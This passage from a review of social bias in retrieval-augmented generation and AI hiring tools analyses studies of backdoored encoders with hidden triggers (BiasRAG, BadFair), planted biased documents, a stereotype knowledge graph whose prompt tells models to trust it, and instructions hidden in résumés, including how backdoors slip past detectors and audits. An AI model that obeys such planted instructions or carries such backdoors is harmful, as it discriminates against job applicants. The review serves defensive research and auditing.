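A possible narrower explanation for the BBQ result is that the model copied the definite answers in its examples, since every fair document came from a question whose correct answer names a person. A staff handbook wouldn't necessarily have this effect. Adding fair documents whose correct answer is "unknown" would test the idea. Copying can't explain why clean documents also increased bias in the reading task, which has no "unknown" option. But if those documents were the pupils' real results and girls did score higher on average, retrieval may have passed on a true difference.

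### Whether the documents, the search or the model adds the bias

In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) varied the documents, the search method and the model separately. Their 64,142 documents were single sentences from nine bias datasets, many of them in pairs such as "women don't know how to drive" and the same claim about men. They tested 16 models on BBQ with ten retrieved sentences per question. Their score for ambiguous questions is the percentage of stereotyped answers minus the percentage of counter-stereotyped ones. The table shows the gender results for five models.

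| Model | No documents | Stereotyped documents | Mixed documents | Anti-stereotyped documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 5.16 | 14.53 | 11.31 | 4.51 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 5.65 | 14.68 | 6.80 | 0.74 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −2.83 | 6.30 | 0.69 | −10.47 |
| Qwen2.5 72B Instruct | −0.45 | 12.21 | 5.80 | 0.79 |
| o4-mini | 2.12 | 9.67 | 7.24 | 4.81 |

Stereotyped documents raised the bias scores of all 16 models, and for ten of them the confidence intervals with and without documents didn't overlap. Low bias without documents did little to prevent this, as with the Qwen model. The average gender score also rose in Chinese, from 8.96 to 31.76, and in Japanese, from 1.50 to 11.22.

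The evidence about mixed collections is much weaker. The score rose in eight of the 16 models and fell in the other eight, and the only change with non-overlapping intervals was a fall. Zhang and colleagues also write that anti-stereotyped documents lowered the bias of every model, but in their figures the score rose slightly for three, including o4-mini.

The search method made less difference than the documents. Zhang and colleagues compared two embedding-based searches with one that matches words. The word-matching search returned the smallest share of stereotyped sentences, 46%, yet produced the highest score in four of five models, perhaps because sentences that shared the question's exact words seemed more relevant. However, only GPT-3.5's score was clearly higher than it was without documents, and Hu and colleagues found that word matching had little effect on their results.

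Retrieved stereotypes had far less influence when the question contained the answer. In hiring, they might therefore matter most when an application leaves a question unanswered, such as whether the candidate would stay in the job. Nobody has tested this by giving a model matched résumés and changing only the retrieved text.

A search can also favour one group even when the documents contain no stereotypes. In *Mitigating Bias in RAG*, Kim, Springer and colleagues (2025) asked models questions that either a man or a woman could correctly fit, such as who is a famous athlete. They measured bias as the share of answers about women minus the share about men. Without documents, six models scored between −0.51 and −0.67, so if every answer named one person, 76% to 84% of them were men. The embedding model that chose the documents was less biased towards men, with a score of −0.25, and adding its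 top document barely changed the models' scores.

Kim and colleagues then trained versions of the embedding model that increasingly preferred documents about women. The bias of the whole system followed a straight line:

R = sE + L + ε

R is the system's bias, E is the bias of the retrieved documents, L is the model's bias without documents, and s is how strongly the model responds to them. ε covers other influences, such as irrelevant documents. Suppose L is −0.5, s is 0.8 and ε is 0. A neutral search leaves the system's bias at −0.5. To bring it to 0, E has to be 0.625, so about 81% of the top documents have to be about women. Kim and colleagues found that an embedding model with 109 million parameters could offset the bias of a language model with 405 billion. However, if the documents were applicants' résumés, a search adjusted like this would itself favour women.

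Most RAG systems retrieve several documents, and their order also affects bias. Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, asked four open models to choose between a man and a woman who both fitted a stated occupation. They varied the gender of the person described at each document position and gave each position its own weight in a linear formula. Across their gender and political tests, the formula predicted the bias of new combinations in 17 of 24 settings.

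The weights differed between models. Some were negative, so a document about a woman in that position made the model choose the man more often. An employer couldn't balance such a system just by retrieving equal numbers of documents about men and women. Zhao and colleagues also cite experiments by Wu and colleagues in which both the search and the model were major sources of bias.

### Ordinary text and deliberate counterweights

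Collections made of stereotypes are a worst case, and most real collections are more varied. Parihar and Cheng (2026), in *Evaluating Social Bias in RAG Systems*, retrieved 250-word passages from Wikipedia or from a sample of web pages. They asked Llama 3 8B to fill a gap in a sentence with either a stereotyped or an anti-stereotyped word. For stereotypes about professions, its bias score fell from 3.72 to 3.01 with Wikipedia and to 2.86 with web pages. The score fell for all of the ten categories except socioeconomic status. When the model also had to reason step by step, the profession score rose to 4.38 with Wikipedia and 4.90 with web pages.

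These changes may partly reflect changes in how certain the model was. The score is the difference between the two words' log-probabilities, but a preference for the anti-stereotyped word counts as zero. Suppose a model prefers the stereotyped word by 4 in half of the sentences and the anti-stereotyped word by 4 in the rest. Its average score is 2, even though it favours neither kind of word overall. If extra text makes the model less certain and both preferences shrink to 3, the score falls to 1.5 although the model is as balanced as before. Reasoning could raise the score by making the model more certain.

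The reduction also depended on the model, so retrieving ordinary documents does not reliably raise or lower bias. Mistral 7B's profession score rose slightly, from 1.80 to 1.88 with Wikipedia and 1.93 with web pages. *The Other Side of the Coin* (2025) reports that retrieval often made small models less fair, including Llama 3 8B, whose bias fell in Parihar and Cheng's experiment.

A developer can also choose documents that counteract stereotypes. *CatRAG* (2026) describes a collection of short factual texts for this purpose. If someone asks whether John or Mary is more likely to be a nurse, the system may fetch a passage stating that nurses include people of all genders. Such a collection can overcorrect, as Mistral's score of −10.47 with anti-stereotyped sentences shows.

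Summarising the documents before the model reads them seems safer. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write neutral summaries of the retrieved stereotypes, which lowered the scores of all four models they tested. GPT-3.5's score fell from 14.53 to 6.38. Instructions were less dependable, as in the hiring experiments. A two-step prompt that told the model to ignore stereotypes lowered GPT-3.5's score to 0 but raised Qwen2.5 14B Instruct's from 4.61 to 16.76.

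### A stereotype graph as an attack

Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues (2024), in *BiasKG*, appear to have been the first to build a knowledge graph of stereotypes to make models give biased answers. They took 25,602 entries from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of social stereotypes, and had GPT-4 rewrite them as 51,371 triples. To give an invented example, "older women can't use computers" would become (older women, cannot use, computers). GPT-4 also linked combined groups to the broader groups they belong to, as in (older women, belong to, women).

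For each question, the system searches the graph in two steps, using embeddings to measure similarity:

1. It finds the groups and stereotypes closest to the question.
2. It follows their links to other entries in the graph and keeps the closest of those too.

The system then collects every triple involving one of these entries, ranks the triples by their similarity to the question and puts the top few in the prompt. The second step lets a question about older women also bring up stereotypes about women in general. The prompt presents the triples as common sense and tells the model to trust them over its own knowledge. The attacker doesn't need access to the model's weights, but must control what enters the prompt.

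Luo and colleagues tested five models from 2023 on BBQ and reported a "deception rate", the share of biased answers. They asked for each answer both with and without an explanation. Answers in the wrong format counted as invalid, and inspection showed that most of these were refusals. The published rates appear to include invalid answers in the total, while the last column of the table excludes them.

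| Model | Explanation requested | Biased answers, without and with graph | Invalid answers, without and with graph | Biased share of valid answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | yes | 14.1% → 26.4% | 0.2% → 1.3% | 14.1% → 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | no | 7.3% → 13.6% | 4.8% → 4.9% | 7.7% → 14.3% |
| GPT-4 | yes | 1.5% → 7.0% | 0.1% → 16.6% | 1.5% → 8.4% |
| GPT-4 | no | 1.6% → 8.9% | 0.1% → 2.9% | 1.6% → 9.2% |
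| Mistral 7B | yes | 36.3% → 59.7% | 0% → 0% | 36.3% → 59.7% |
| Mistral 7B | no | 48.3% → 46.2% | 0% → 0% | 48.3% → 46.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | yes | 65.9% → 66.0% | 1.0% → 0.7% | 66.6% → 66.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | no | 63.2% → 43.4% | 5.3% → 34.5% | 66.7% → 66.3% |
| Llama 2 13B | yes | 54.6% → 61.6% | 17.1% → 7.4% | 65.9% → 66.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | no | 61.8% → 57.9% | 7.1% → 12.6% | 66.5% → 66.2% |

The abstract claims that the method increases bias in all models, but the rate fell for Mistral and both Llama 2 models in the condition without an explanation. The main text excludes Llama 2 from the claim but includes Mistral. It also describes GPT-4's increase with an explanation as "almost tripling", although the rate more than quadrupled, from 1.5% to 7.0%.

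The Llama 2 results look like random guessing. If both wrong options in a BBQ question count as biased, a model that guesses at random among the three options will score 66.7%. Once the invalid answers are removed, all eight Llama 2 figures are between 65.9% and 66.7%. The graph seems only to have changed how often these models refused. Llama 2 7B's score appeared to fall from 63.2% to 43.4% because the model refused more often.

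This also suggests that the deception rate counts every wrong answer as biased, even one that goes against the stereotype. If so, the increase for GPT-3.5 may partly reflect errors caused by irrelevant triples. The baseline can't rule this out, because it left out both the triples and the instruction to trust them. A test with neutral triples and the same instruction would separate the effect of the stereotypes from that of the extra text.

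Other figures in *BiasKG* also make the size of the effect uncertain. In a breakdown by question type, GPT-3.5's rate went from 20.9% to 20.3% on ambiguous questions and from 14.4% to 15.1% on the others. The average of the two stayed at about 17.7%, whereas the rate nearly doubled in the main results. Llama 2 7B's rate without an explanation is 43.4% in the main results but 78.1% in a comparison of temperatures, even though both used the same temperature.

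### The attack on newer models

The published version, *Red-Teaming for Uncovering Societal Bias in Large Language Models* (Luo, Ghawanmeh and colleagues, 2025), used a subset of 5,841 BBQ questions and mostly newer models. It reports the share of valid answers that were biased, and counts refusals separately. It also states that two of BBQ's three options are biased, which fits the explanation of the Llama 2 results.

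| Model | Biased answers, with explanation | Biased answers, no explanation | Refusals under attack (with, without explanation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 40.8% → 46.0% | 37.2% → 40.8% | 3.3%, 3.3% |
| GPT-4o | 9.0% → 18.7% | 16.5% → 20.6% | 0.6%, 0.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 27.2% → 26.9% | 26.7% → 27.2% | 0%, 0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (distilled) | 7.0% → 9.6% | 10.0% → 10.9% | 6.8%, 6.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 22.3% → 24.8% | 23.0% → 32.2% | 42.6%, 31.1% |
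| Llama 3 70B | 9.8% → 17.9% | 11.3% → 19.3% | 42.7%, 34.1% |

GPT-4o provides the clearest evidence that the attack increases bias, because its rate of biased answers doubled with an explanation and it hardly ever refused. The increase for Llama 3 70B is mostly an effect of refusals. With an explanation, it gave about 10 biased answers per 100 questions both before and during the attack, but under attack it also refused about 43. It had previously answered most of those correctly, so biased answers made up a larger share of the rest. For Llama 3 8B, the number of biased answers per 100 questions fell from about 22 to 14. The two versions of the study are therefore open to opposite errors, since counting refusals in the total can hide a rise in bias, while leaving them out can make bias appear to rise when it hasn't.

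In the new version, Mistral 7B's rate hardly changed, although in the first version it had risen by 23 points with an explanation, the largest increase. Luo and colleagues report that GPT-3.5's results also differed significantly between the versions, and they advise caution about commercial models, which can change under the same name. That wouldn't explain the difference for Mistral 7B, whose weights are public, unless Luo and colleagues used another release. The prompts and the set of questions also changed. Even so, they repeat in the new abstract that the method increases bias in all models.

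The graph had more effect when the models had to agree or disagree with stereotypes directly. Llama 3 70B's agreement rose from 38.8% to 70.4% with an explanation and from 21.9% to 72.8% without one. GPT-4o's rose from 0.4% to 27.9% with an explanation, but fell from 0.9% to 0% without one. The models had been told to trust similar statements, so their agreement may reflect following instructions more than belief. This task is also even less like judging a candidate than BBQ is. The newest of these models date from early 2025 or before, so the results don't show how the models of late 2026 would respond.

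### Prompts designed to induce bias

*FLEX* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark that tests a related weakness without retrieved documents. It takes questions from BBQ, StereoSet and a similar dataset, and adds prompts meant to make models abandon a neutral answer. Some prompts assign the model a persona, some discourage it from abstaining, and others introduce typing errors or reword the question. To build the set of 3,145 items, Jung and colleagues kept questions that GPT-3.5 had answered neutrally, then chose prompts that made it fail in at least three of five attempts.

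| Model | Accuracy on original questions | Accuracy on FLEX | Correct answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.8% | 78.4% | 14.7% |
| Solar 10.7B | 76.7% | 51.9% | 38.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 66.6% | 36.5% | 47.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 59.0% | 40.5% | 38.9% |
| Llama 2 13B | 46.5% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Gemma 7B | 29.2% | 8.2% | 81.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 14.9% | 10.9% | 52.7% |

The last column, which Jung and colleagues call the attack success rate, overstates the damage because it ignores answers that change from wrong to right. When the prompts discouraged GPT-4o from declining to answer, 6.4% of its correct answers became wrong, but its accuracy rose from 91.3% to 91.5%, so at least as many wrong answers must have become right. Jung and colleagues ran GPT-4o at temperature 1, so some of its answers would have changed without any attack.

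Noise can't explain the largest falls, however. The same kind of prompt reduced Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 73.4% to 19.5%. Llama 3 8B was more accurate than Mistral 7B on the original questions but less accurate on FLEX, so a developer who chose by ordinary scores would have picked the model that these prompts affected more.

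## Poisoned documents, hidden triggers and defences

Luo and colleagues' stereotype graph works only for an attacker who already controls what enters the model's prompt. Other attacks introduce the bias earlier. Poisoning means adding or altering data so that a system using it behaves as the attacker wants. A backdoor is behaviour planted in training that appears only when a chosen trigger, such as a particular word, is present. The experiments below measured answers to questions, generated text and simple classifications, so their success rates can't be read directly as rates of rejected applicants.

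### What an attacker can reach

*Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on RAG systems, distinguishes three targets: the document collection, the retriever (the component that picks documents for a question) and the language model that writes the answer. An attacker who can only add documents depends on the retriever to pick them. Tampering with the retriever removes that dependence, and tampering with the model's training data can change its answers even when every document is sound.

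Attacks also differ in how much the attacker has to know about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker can inspect the internal numbers of the retriever or the model and use them to calculate which text will work best, while in a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the inputs and outputs. Tran and colleagues note that many attacks need white-box access and that it is uncertain how well these would work without it. Most of the attacks they cover aim to produce false answers or extract private documents, and they name only two, BRRA and BiasRAG, that aim to make a RAG system unfair.

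### Planting biased documents

Wang and colleagues introduced the Biased Retrieval and Reward Attack (BRRA) in June 2025. The attack first uses an optimisation procedure to produce biased documents that look credible. It then shifts the embeddings of these documents towards the attacker's target questions and adjusts the ranking, so that a planted document ranks first when several are about equally similar to the question. If a genuine document has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with the question and a planted one has 0.70, a very small shift is enough to reverse their order. Finally, the attack turns the model's biased answers into new documents and adds those to the collection too, where they can influence later answers.

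In the most striking result, Llama 3 8B's rate of stereotyped answers to questions about age rose from 20% to 90%. Each rate appears to be based on only 15 to 20 questions. If there were 20, the model went from 4 stereotyped answers to 18, and the 95% confidence intervals would be about 8% to 42% before the attack and 70% to 97% after. Chance can't explain such an increase, but its true size could be anywhere from moderate to very large.

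The attack also seems to need more access than Tran and colleagues suggest when they describe BRRA as operating largely in a black-box setting. That description fits the planted documents, since anyone who can edit a web page or upload a file might be able to add one. But a system normally computes a document's embeddings when it takes the document in, and stores them in its own index. Somebody who can change those embeddings, or the order in which the index returns documents, already has administrative access to the system. Testing the planted documents alone, with the embeddings and ranking untouched, would better show what an outsider could do.

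The feedback step is more plausible, and it may not need an attacker. A recruitment system might save a model's written assessments and later retrieve them as background on similar candidates. If an early assessment makes the unfounded claim that an older applicant is slow to learn, the system can retrieve that claim as evidence about the next older applicant. An employer could prevent this by keeping model-written notes out of the collection, or by labelling them so that the retriever skips them.

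### A trigger in the retriever

In *Your RAG is Unfair*, Bagwe, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2025) present BiasRAG, an attack they built to expose this weakness. It compromises the retriever before the victim installs it. Developers often download a ready-made query encoder, the model that turns a question into an embedding, from a public website and adapt it to their own needs. The attacker publishes a tampered encoder there and waits for someone to adopt it.

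The attacker trains the encoder with three aims:

- When a question concerns the target group and contains the trigger, its embedding should move towards words associated with a stereotype.
- When a question contains the trigger but concerns another group, it should still match the relevant documents.
- When a question concerns the target group but lacks the trigger, it should match the relevant documents and stay away from the stereotyped words.

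In a second phase, the attacker adds fluent, biased documents about the target group to the victim's collection. The tampered encoder then matches questions containing the trigger to these documents.

Bagwe and colleagues tested BiasRAG mainly with GPT-3.5, using BBQ for question answering and the BOLD benchmark for text generation. They counted how many answers contained at least one word from a list of biased words, then subtracted the count for an untampered system. The table shows their results for stereotyped content, in percentage points.

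| Target group | Increase with the trigger | Increase without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Jewish people | 85.2 | 13.0 |
| Older people | 76.4 | 14.4 |
| Women | 74.9 | 12.5 |
| African Americans | 72.0 | 12.5 |

The effect was also specific to the target. When the attack targeted Jewish people, the increases for Sikhs, Muslims and Hindus were between 5.8 and 9.6 points. The attack succeeded on the generation task 90% of the time with both phases, but about 60% of the time when the researchers left out either one. Combining two earlier attacks, one on the retriever and one on the documents, achieved only 24.7%.

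Counting words is a crude way to measure bias, because an answer that mentions a stereotype to reject it would count as a success. Bagwe and colleagues acknowledge that human judgements would make the results more reliable.

The claim that the attack stays hidden is weaker. The abstract describes the planted documents as undetectable under standard fairness evaluations, but the right-hand column shows 12 to 14 extra points of stereotyped answers when no trigger is present. The increase was 22 points on the main generation task and 33 for derogatory content about women. An ordinary bias test could well detect increases of that size. The measure is also ambiguous. An untampered system should score 0 by definition, but one scores 87% in another part of the study, where the measure appears to record accuracy instead.

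Bagwe and colleagues also put the loss of usefulness at under 0.6%, but in their own results accuracy fell from 85.4% to 83.2% in text generation and from 78.9% to 71.1% in question answering. The tampered retriever had a relevant document in its top five results 82% of the time, down from 90%. A developer comparing several encoders might reject this one for poor performance without suspecting an attack.

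Adapting the encoder may also weaken the backdoor. The attack's success rate was 59% after ten steps of further training and 60% after twenty. Bagwe and colleagues take this as evidence that the attack persists, because the rate stayed level and was higher than that of an earlier attack. But if the encoder started at 90%, the first ten steps removed about a third of the effect. A developer adapting an encoder to recruitment documents would normally train it for much longer than twenty steps.

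The choice of language model offered little protection. In a comparison on BOLD, the attack succeeded 79% of the time with GPT-3.5, 80% with GPT-4 and 85% with Llama 2, all of which are several generations old.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker who can alter training data doesn't need a document collection. *BadFair* (Xue, Lou and Zheng, 2024) assumes an attacker who can change part of a public dataset but never sees the model later trained on it. The attacker wants a classifier that treats groups equally in ordinary use but discriminates against one of them when the trigger appears.

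The experiments show why this is harder than planting an ordinary backdoor. In the main test, the models classified online comments as toxic or harmless, and the attacker wanted toxic comments about Jewish topics to pass as harmless. The table gives the share of triggered comments that RoBERTa assigned to the attacker's chosen class.

| What the attacker changes in the training data | Target group | Other group |
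|---|---|---|
| Trigger and false label for every group | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Trigger and false label for the target group only | 97.6% | 97.4% |
| As above, plus the trigger with correct labels for the other group | 79.5% | 24.4% |
| As above, with a trigger optimised on a substitute model | 91.1% | 21.8% |

Poisoning only the examples about the target group changed almost nothing, because the model learned that the trigger means "harmless" whoever the comment is about. The model became selective only when its training data also paired the trigger with correct labels for comments about the other group. Even then, the trigger affected about a fifth of the comments about that other group.

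Across three tasks and three models, the attack's average success rate for the target group was about 90%. In the test closest to hiring, where the target group was women and the models judged whether a sentence was positive or negative, the rates ranged from 78% to 84%. One of the models was Llama 3 8B, but Xue and colleagues trained only a small classifying layer on top of it, so the result is weak evidence about a chatbot that reads a résumé and writes an assessment. The main comparison with earlier attacks also used a poisoning rate of 15%, which is a lot of data for an outsider to alter unnoticed.

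Without the trigger, the poisoned RoBERTa model was only 0.9 points less accurate than a clean one, and the accuracy gap between the groups grew from 2.7 to 3.2 points. Unlike BiasRAG, this attack would be difficult to find with a normal bias test. A matched-résumé experiment would miss it too, because an auditor who didn't know the trigger would send applications without it and find no unusual gap.

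Tools designed to find backdoors did little better. Xue and colleagues tested two that detected almost all models with ordinary backdoors. Given 50 clean models and 50 poisoned by BadFair, the tools detected only 6 and 9 of the poisoned ones. Their overall accuracy was 54% and 58%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A version of one tool that searched for triggers group by group reached 70% accuracy, but was tested on only 20 models. Random guessing would get at least 14 of 20 right about 6% of the time, so the improvement is uncertain.

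Fewer poisoned examples may be enough when the attacker doesn't need to be so selective. In *Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks*, Yavuz and Gursoy (2024) added a phrase praising a male actor as strong to some film reviews, labelled those reviews negative, and trained classifiers on the data. With 3% of the training data poisoned, many of the models classified every positive review containing the phrase as negative. At 5%, two of the models, BERT and RoBERTa, also did this when the reviews contained related words absent from the poisoned reviews. When software paraphrased the reviews, the attack's success rate against these two models fell to between about 30% and 40% on one of the two datasets.

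Yavuz and Gursoy call the result a bias against men, but none of their four measures compares the phrase with a matching one about a woman. The BadFair results suggest that a model that has seen the trigger with only one group tends to apply what it has learned to everyone. Yavuz and Gursoy's classifiers may therefore have learned that praise for any strong performer, man or woman, is negative.

### Attacks on classifiers trained on past records

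A related attack works without a trigger and targets prediction systems in general rather than language models. In *Adversarial Bias*, Chan and Tong (2025) tried to make classifiers discriminate by gender on three datasets about credit, drug use and reoffending. The attack adds records in which the outcome always matches the person's gender, so that the classifier treats gender as the best predictor of the outcome.

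They prove that this works for naive Bayes, a simple classifier that scores each possible outcome y by multiplying probabilities estimated from past records:

score(y) = P(y) × P(s | y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(x_K | y)

Here s is the person's group and x₁ to x_K are the other features, such as years of experience. The classifier predicts the outcome with the higher score. The added records move P(s | y) towards 1 for the outcome the attacker wants for that group and towards 0 for the other outcome. They also balance the two outcomes and weaken the link between the other features and the outcome. With enough added records, the group alone determines every prediction.

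The effect of poisoning depends on how many records the attacker can add. In an invented hiring example, there are 200 past applications, 100 accepted and 100 rejected, and women make up half of each group, so gender doesn't help predict the outcome. If an attacker adds 100 rejected women and 100 accepted men, women make up 25% of the accepted applicants and 75% of the rejected ones. For two candidates whose other features don't favour either outcome, the classifier now gives the woman a 25% chance of acceptance and the man a 75% chance. If the attacker can add only five of each, the estimates are 47.6% and 52.4%.

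Chan and Tong choose records that influence the classifier more than random ones would. Their abstract describes injecting a small fraction of data, but their main results come from adding as many poisoned records as there were real ones. Accuracy fell by 4 to 42 percentage points, depending on the data and the type of classifier. For logistic regression on the reoffending data, the gap between men and women in favourable predictions grew by 77 points while accuracy fell by 28. An earlier attack had already widened the gap by 61 points while reducing accuracy by only 13. An organisation that checked its new classifier against known outcomes would be unlikely to deploy one that had become so much less accurate.

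This attack threatens older hiring software that learns from past ratings, rather than language models that score résumés without using such ratings. Biased managers could have the same effect as an attacker, since the classifier can't distinguish a planted record of a rejected woman from a real one.

### Defences and what they assume

Tran and colleagues review defences that can act at several points. A system can give more weight to documents from trusted sources, move suspicious ones down the ranking or remove those that disagree with the rest. It can also answer the question from each document separately and combine the answers, so that a few planted documents can't decide the result. Other tools trace a bad answer back to the document that caused it. These tools could help an employer investigate a complaint, but only after somebody has noticed a problem.

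Researchers designed most of these methods to stop false facts, and they may work less well against stereotypes. Suppose a system retrieves ten documents about a chemical, three of them planted with a false boiling point. The other seven agree on the right value, so the planted ones stand out. If an attacker instead plants three documents claiming that older workers resist new software, some of the seven genuine ones may repeat the same stereotype. The planted documents then look consistent with the rest, and combining the answers drawn from each document could even give the stereotype a majority. Hu and colleagues found that a 20% share of biased documents was enough to produce biased answers, which suggests that an attacker might need to add very few to those already in the collection.

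The BRRA paper proposes two defences. The first is to search with several wordings of the question. A planted document that closely matches one wording may match the others less well, so it is less likely to dominate the results. The second is to add a fairness instruction to the prompt, chosen to suit the kind of bias in the retrieved text. Both add work, since each extra wording requires another search and the system has to inspect the documents before it can choose an instruction.

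Other evidence on rewording is mixed. *Masking or Mitigating?* compares five ways of rewriting queries across six retrievers. Simple rewriting by a language model reduced the retrievers' biases by 54% overall, but it failed under adversarial conditions that combined several biases. Part of the improvement came from making the similarity scores more variable, which can hide a bias without removing its cause. These biases affect which documents retrievers choose and don't necessarily concern demographic groups. Rewording also won't help much against planted documents about a whole group rather than one question, such as BiasRAG's.

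Bagwe and colleagues tried rewriting and two kinds of filter against BiasRAG.

| Defence | Success rate of the attack |
|---|---|
| None | 59.2% |
| Rewriting the query | 60.8% |
| Filtering the data | 62.6% |
| Removing unnaturally worded text | 57.2% |

None of the three made a clear difference. But the starting point of 59.2% is far below the 90% reported for the full attack, and it matches the study's figure for BiasRAG without the tampered encoder. The researchers may therefore have tested the defences only against the planted documents. If so, the results don't show whether rewriting, which might remove or alter a trigger, would weaken the full attack.

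In the hiring experiments, instructions about fairness failed to prevent gaps when the prompt described a real employer. Matching the instruction to the retrieved text might work better, because the model would receive a specific warning, such as one about age. But the matching can also fail, because a system that doesn't recognise a document as biased can't choose the right warning.

Other defences try to balance the retrieved documents. *Fair RAG* (Haque, Fu and colleagues, 2026) reorders them so that the list is balanced from the top down, then controls how the model uses them. This should help when a search returns mostly documents about men. It is less suited to poisoning, because a list can have equal numbers of documents about men and women even when all those about women are hostile. Checking the documents' content would address that. *Trustworthiness in Retrieval-Augmented Generation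 Systems* (2024) describes one system that does this, Bias-Aware Agent, which looks for skewed evidence during retrieval and shows it to the user.

Bagwe and colleagues recommend recording where a retriever came from, scoring documents for trustworthiness and checking the model's answers for bias. They also suggest rewriting protected attributes in queries, which for a hiring tool would mean removing names and pronouns. An attack on one group can work only if the system can tell who belongs to it, so removing these cues would weaken the attack, although subtler ones would remain.

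### What an attack on a hiring tool would require

An attacker can most easily reach a hiring tool through a document collection that takes in outside material, such as web pages about employers or professions. The attacker would still have to get a planted document retrieved for many different applicants. A screening tool builds its searches from job advertisements and résumés, which vary widely and which an outsider mostly can't see in advance. Tran and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off between precise control over a few questions and influence over many.

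A retrieved stereotype would then compete with the information in the application itself. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that the stereotype would have the most influence where the application leaves a question open. The danger may therefore be greatest with vague criteria, such as "fit" or "potential", because applications rarely contain direct evidence of them.

BiasRAG would need a longer chain of events. The company that makes the hiring tool has to download the attacker's encoder rather than use one from a major supplier. It must also take in the planted documents and not retrain the encoder enough to destroy the backdoor. The trigger then has to appear in the text that the encoder reads, which in hiring would probably come from the résumé or the job advertisement. Applicants have no reason to include a trigger that harms them. An attacker could choose an ordinary phrase that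 many applications already contain, but Bagwe and colleagues concede that this makes the attack easier to notice. An insider who writes the advertisements could insert a rarer phrase.

However, an insider who can edit the collection, the index or the advertisement can often take the simpler route of changing the prompt, the cut-off or the list of approved colleges. This is the strongest reason to doubt that anybody would choose such an elaborate method. The main counterargument is that anyone who reads a changed prompt can see the change, while a backdoor leaves little evidence of intent and can survive an audit. A supplier of components could also affect many employers at once without working for any of them.

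An employer's audit is more likely to find planted documents than triggers. A matched-résumé experiment on the complete system, with its real document collection, should reveal planted documents that affect ordinary applications. The same experiment on the language model alone would miss them, and any experiment would miss documents added after it was run. To find a trigger, an auditor would have to build the matched versions from the employer's actual advertisements and large numbers of real résumés, and would succeed only if the trigger happened to be among them.

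### Instructions hidden in a résumé

Applicants always control one document that the model reads, their own résumé. Some systems can't reliably distinguish text to assess from instructions to follow, so they may carry out a command contained in a document. Tran and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection. An applicant might hide the command from human readers, for instance by making the text the same colour as the page.

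This is a weakness in a screening tool, but it isn't demographic bias. The instruction helps the person who inserted it, whatever their race or gender, and disadvantages everyone else competing for the same interview. A matched-résumé experiment wouldn't detect it, because both versions of the application would contain the same hidden text. The trick would produce a group difference only if members of one group used it more often or the employer checked some applicants' files for it more thoroughly.

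An instruction hidden in one résumé could harm a group if it told the model how to treat other candidates. This requires the system to put several résumés into the same prompt, as it does when it ranks a shortlist. Scoring each applicant in a separate request prevents one résumé from influencing the assessment of another. An employer can also compare the text visible on the page with the text the software extracts from the file, and have a recruiter look at any application where the two differ.

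## Evidence from hiring systems in use

Nearly all the experiments described so far used applications that researchers had written or altered. Records of real applicants can show whether some groups actually do worse, but few are public, and most of those come from software other than language models.

### How many employers use language models

Nobody has published a reliable figure for the share of employers that screen applicants with a language model. *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a Reuters story in Claims Journal, reports that numerous surveys have found more than 80% of US employers use AI tools in hiring. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 90% for the share of employers that screen or rank applicants with algorithms. Both figures cover many kinds of software, with no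 separate count for language models.

Employers also don't always use the AI features in the recruitment software they buy. Workday, one of the largest suppliers, reportedly counts two thirds of the Fortune 500 among its customers. But when a group of job applicants sued Workday, the company told the court that only 112 of the roughly 600 employers they described had switched on any of the AI features in dispute. These employers aren't a representative sample, but the figures suggest that a supplier's number of customers can greatly overstate how many use its AI.

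Outsiders can rarely see what these tools do. Someone who sends matched résumés to an employer sees only the reply, so they can't tell whether software or a person rejected a candidate. Testing the software alone doesn't show which cut-off employers use or whether recruiters follow its advice. Suppliers and employers hold these records and have legal reasons to keep them private.

A ruling in the Workday case shows that such records are hard to get even through a court. On 29 May 2026, a magistrate judge decided that Workday didn't have to hand over its bias-test data, because its lawyers had selected the data to give legal advice. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant data, since the company had no right to demand that data from them. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood advise companies to put lawyers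 in charge of bias testing so that the results stay confidential. If companies follow this advice, more of them may test their tools, but the public will learn less from the tests.

### General models compared with a vendor's own

*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, July 2025) is one of the few comparisons to use real applicants. It compared nine general language models with Match Score, a model built to match candidates with jobs. All four researchers worked for Eightfold, the company that built and sells Match Score.

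The study used about 10,000 pairs of candidates and jobs from 2023 and 2024. The candidates had declared their race, their gender or both, but no model saw this information, and software removed names and other personal details from the résumés. The prompt also told the language models not to judge candidates by protected characteristics. A candidate counted as selected if the model's score was at or above its median score.

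The accuracy measure in the table is the chance that a model scores a randomly chosen successful candidate above a randomly chosen unsuccessful one, so guessing would give 0.5. Successful candidates are those who reached a stage such as an on-site interview or a job offer. The other columns give the lowest impact ratio for any group.

| Model | Accuracy | Gender | Race | Race and gender combined |
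|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.933 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.997 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.77 | 0.873 | 0.718 | 0.603 |
| o3-mini | 0.76 | 0.938 | 0.640 | 0.647 |
| o4-mini | 0.76 | 0.881 | 0.786 | 0.714 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.76 | 0.851 | 0.773 | 0.616 |
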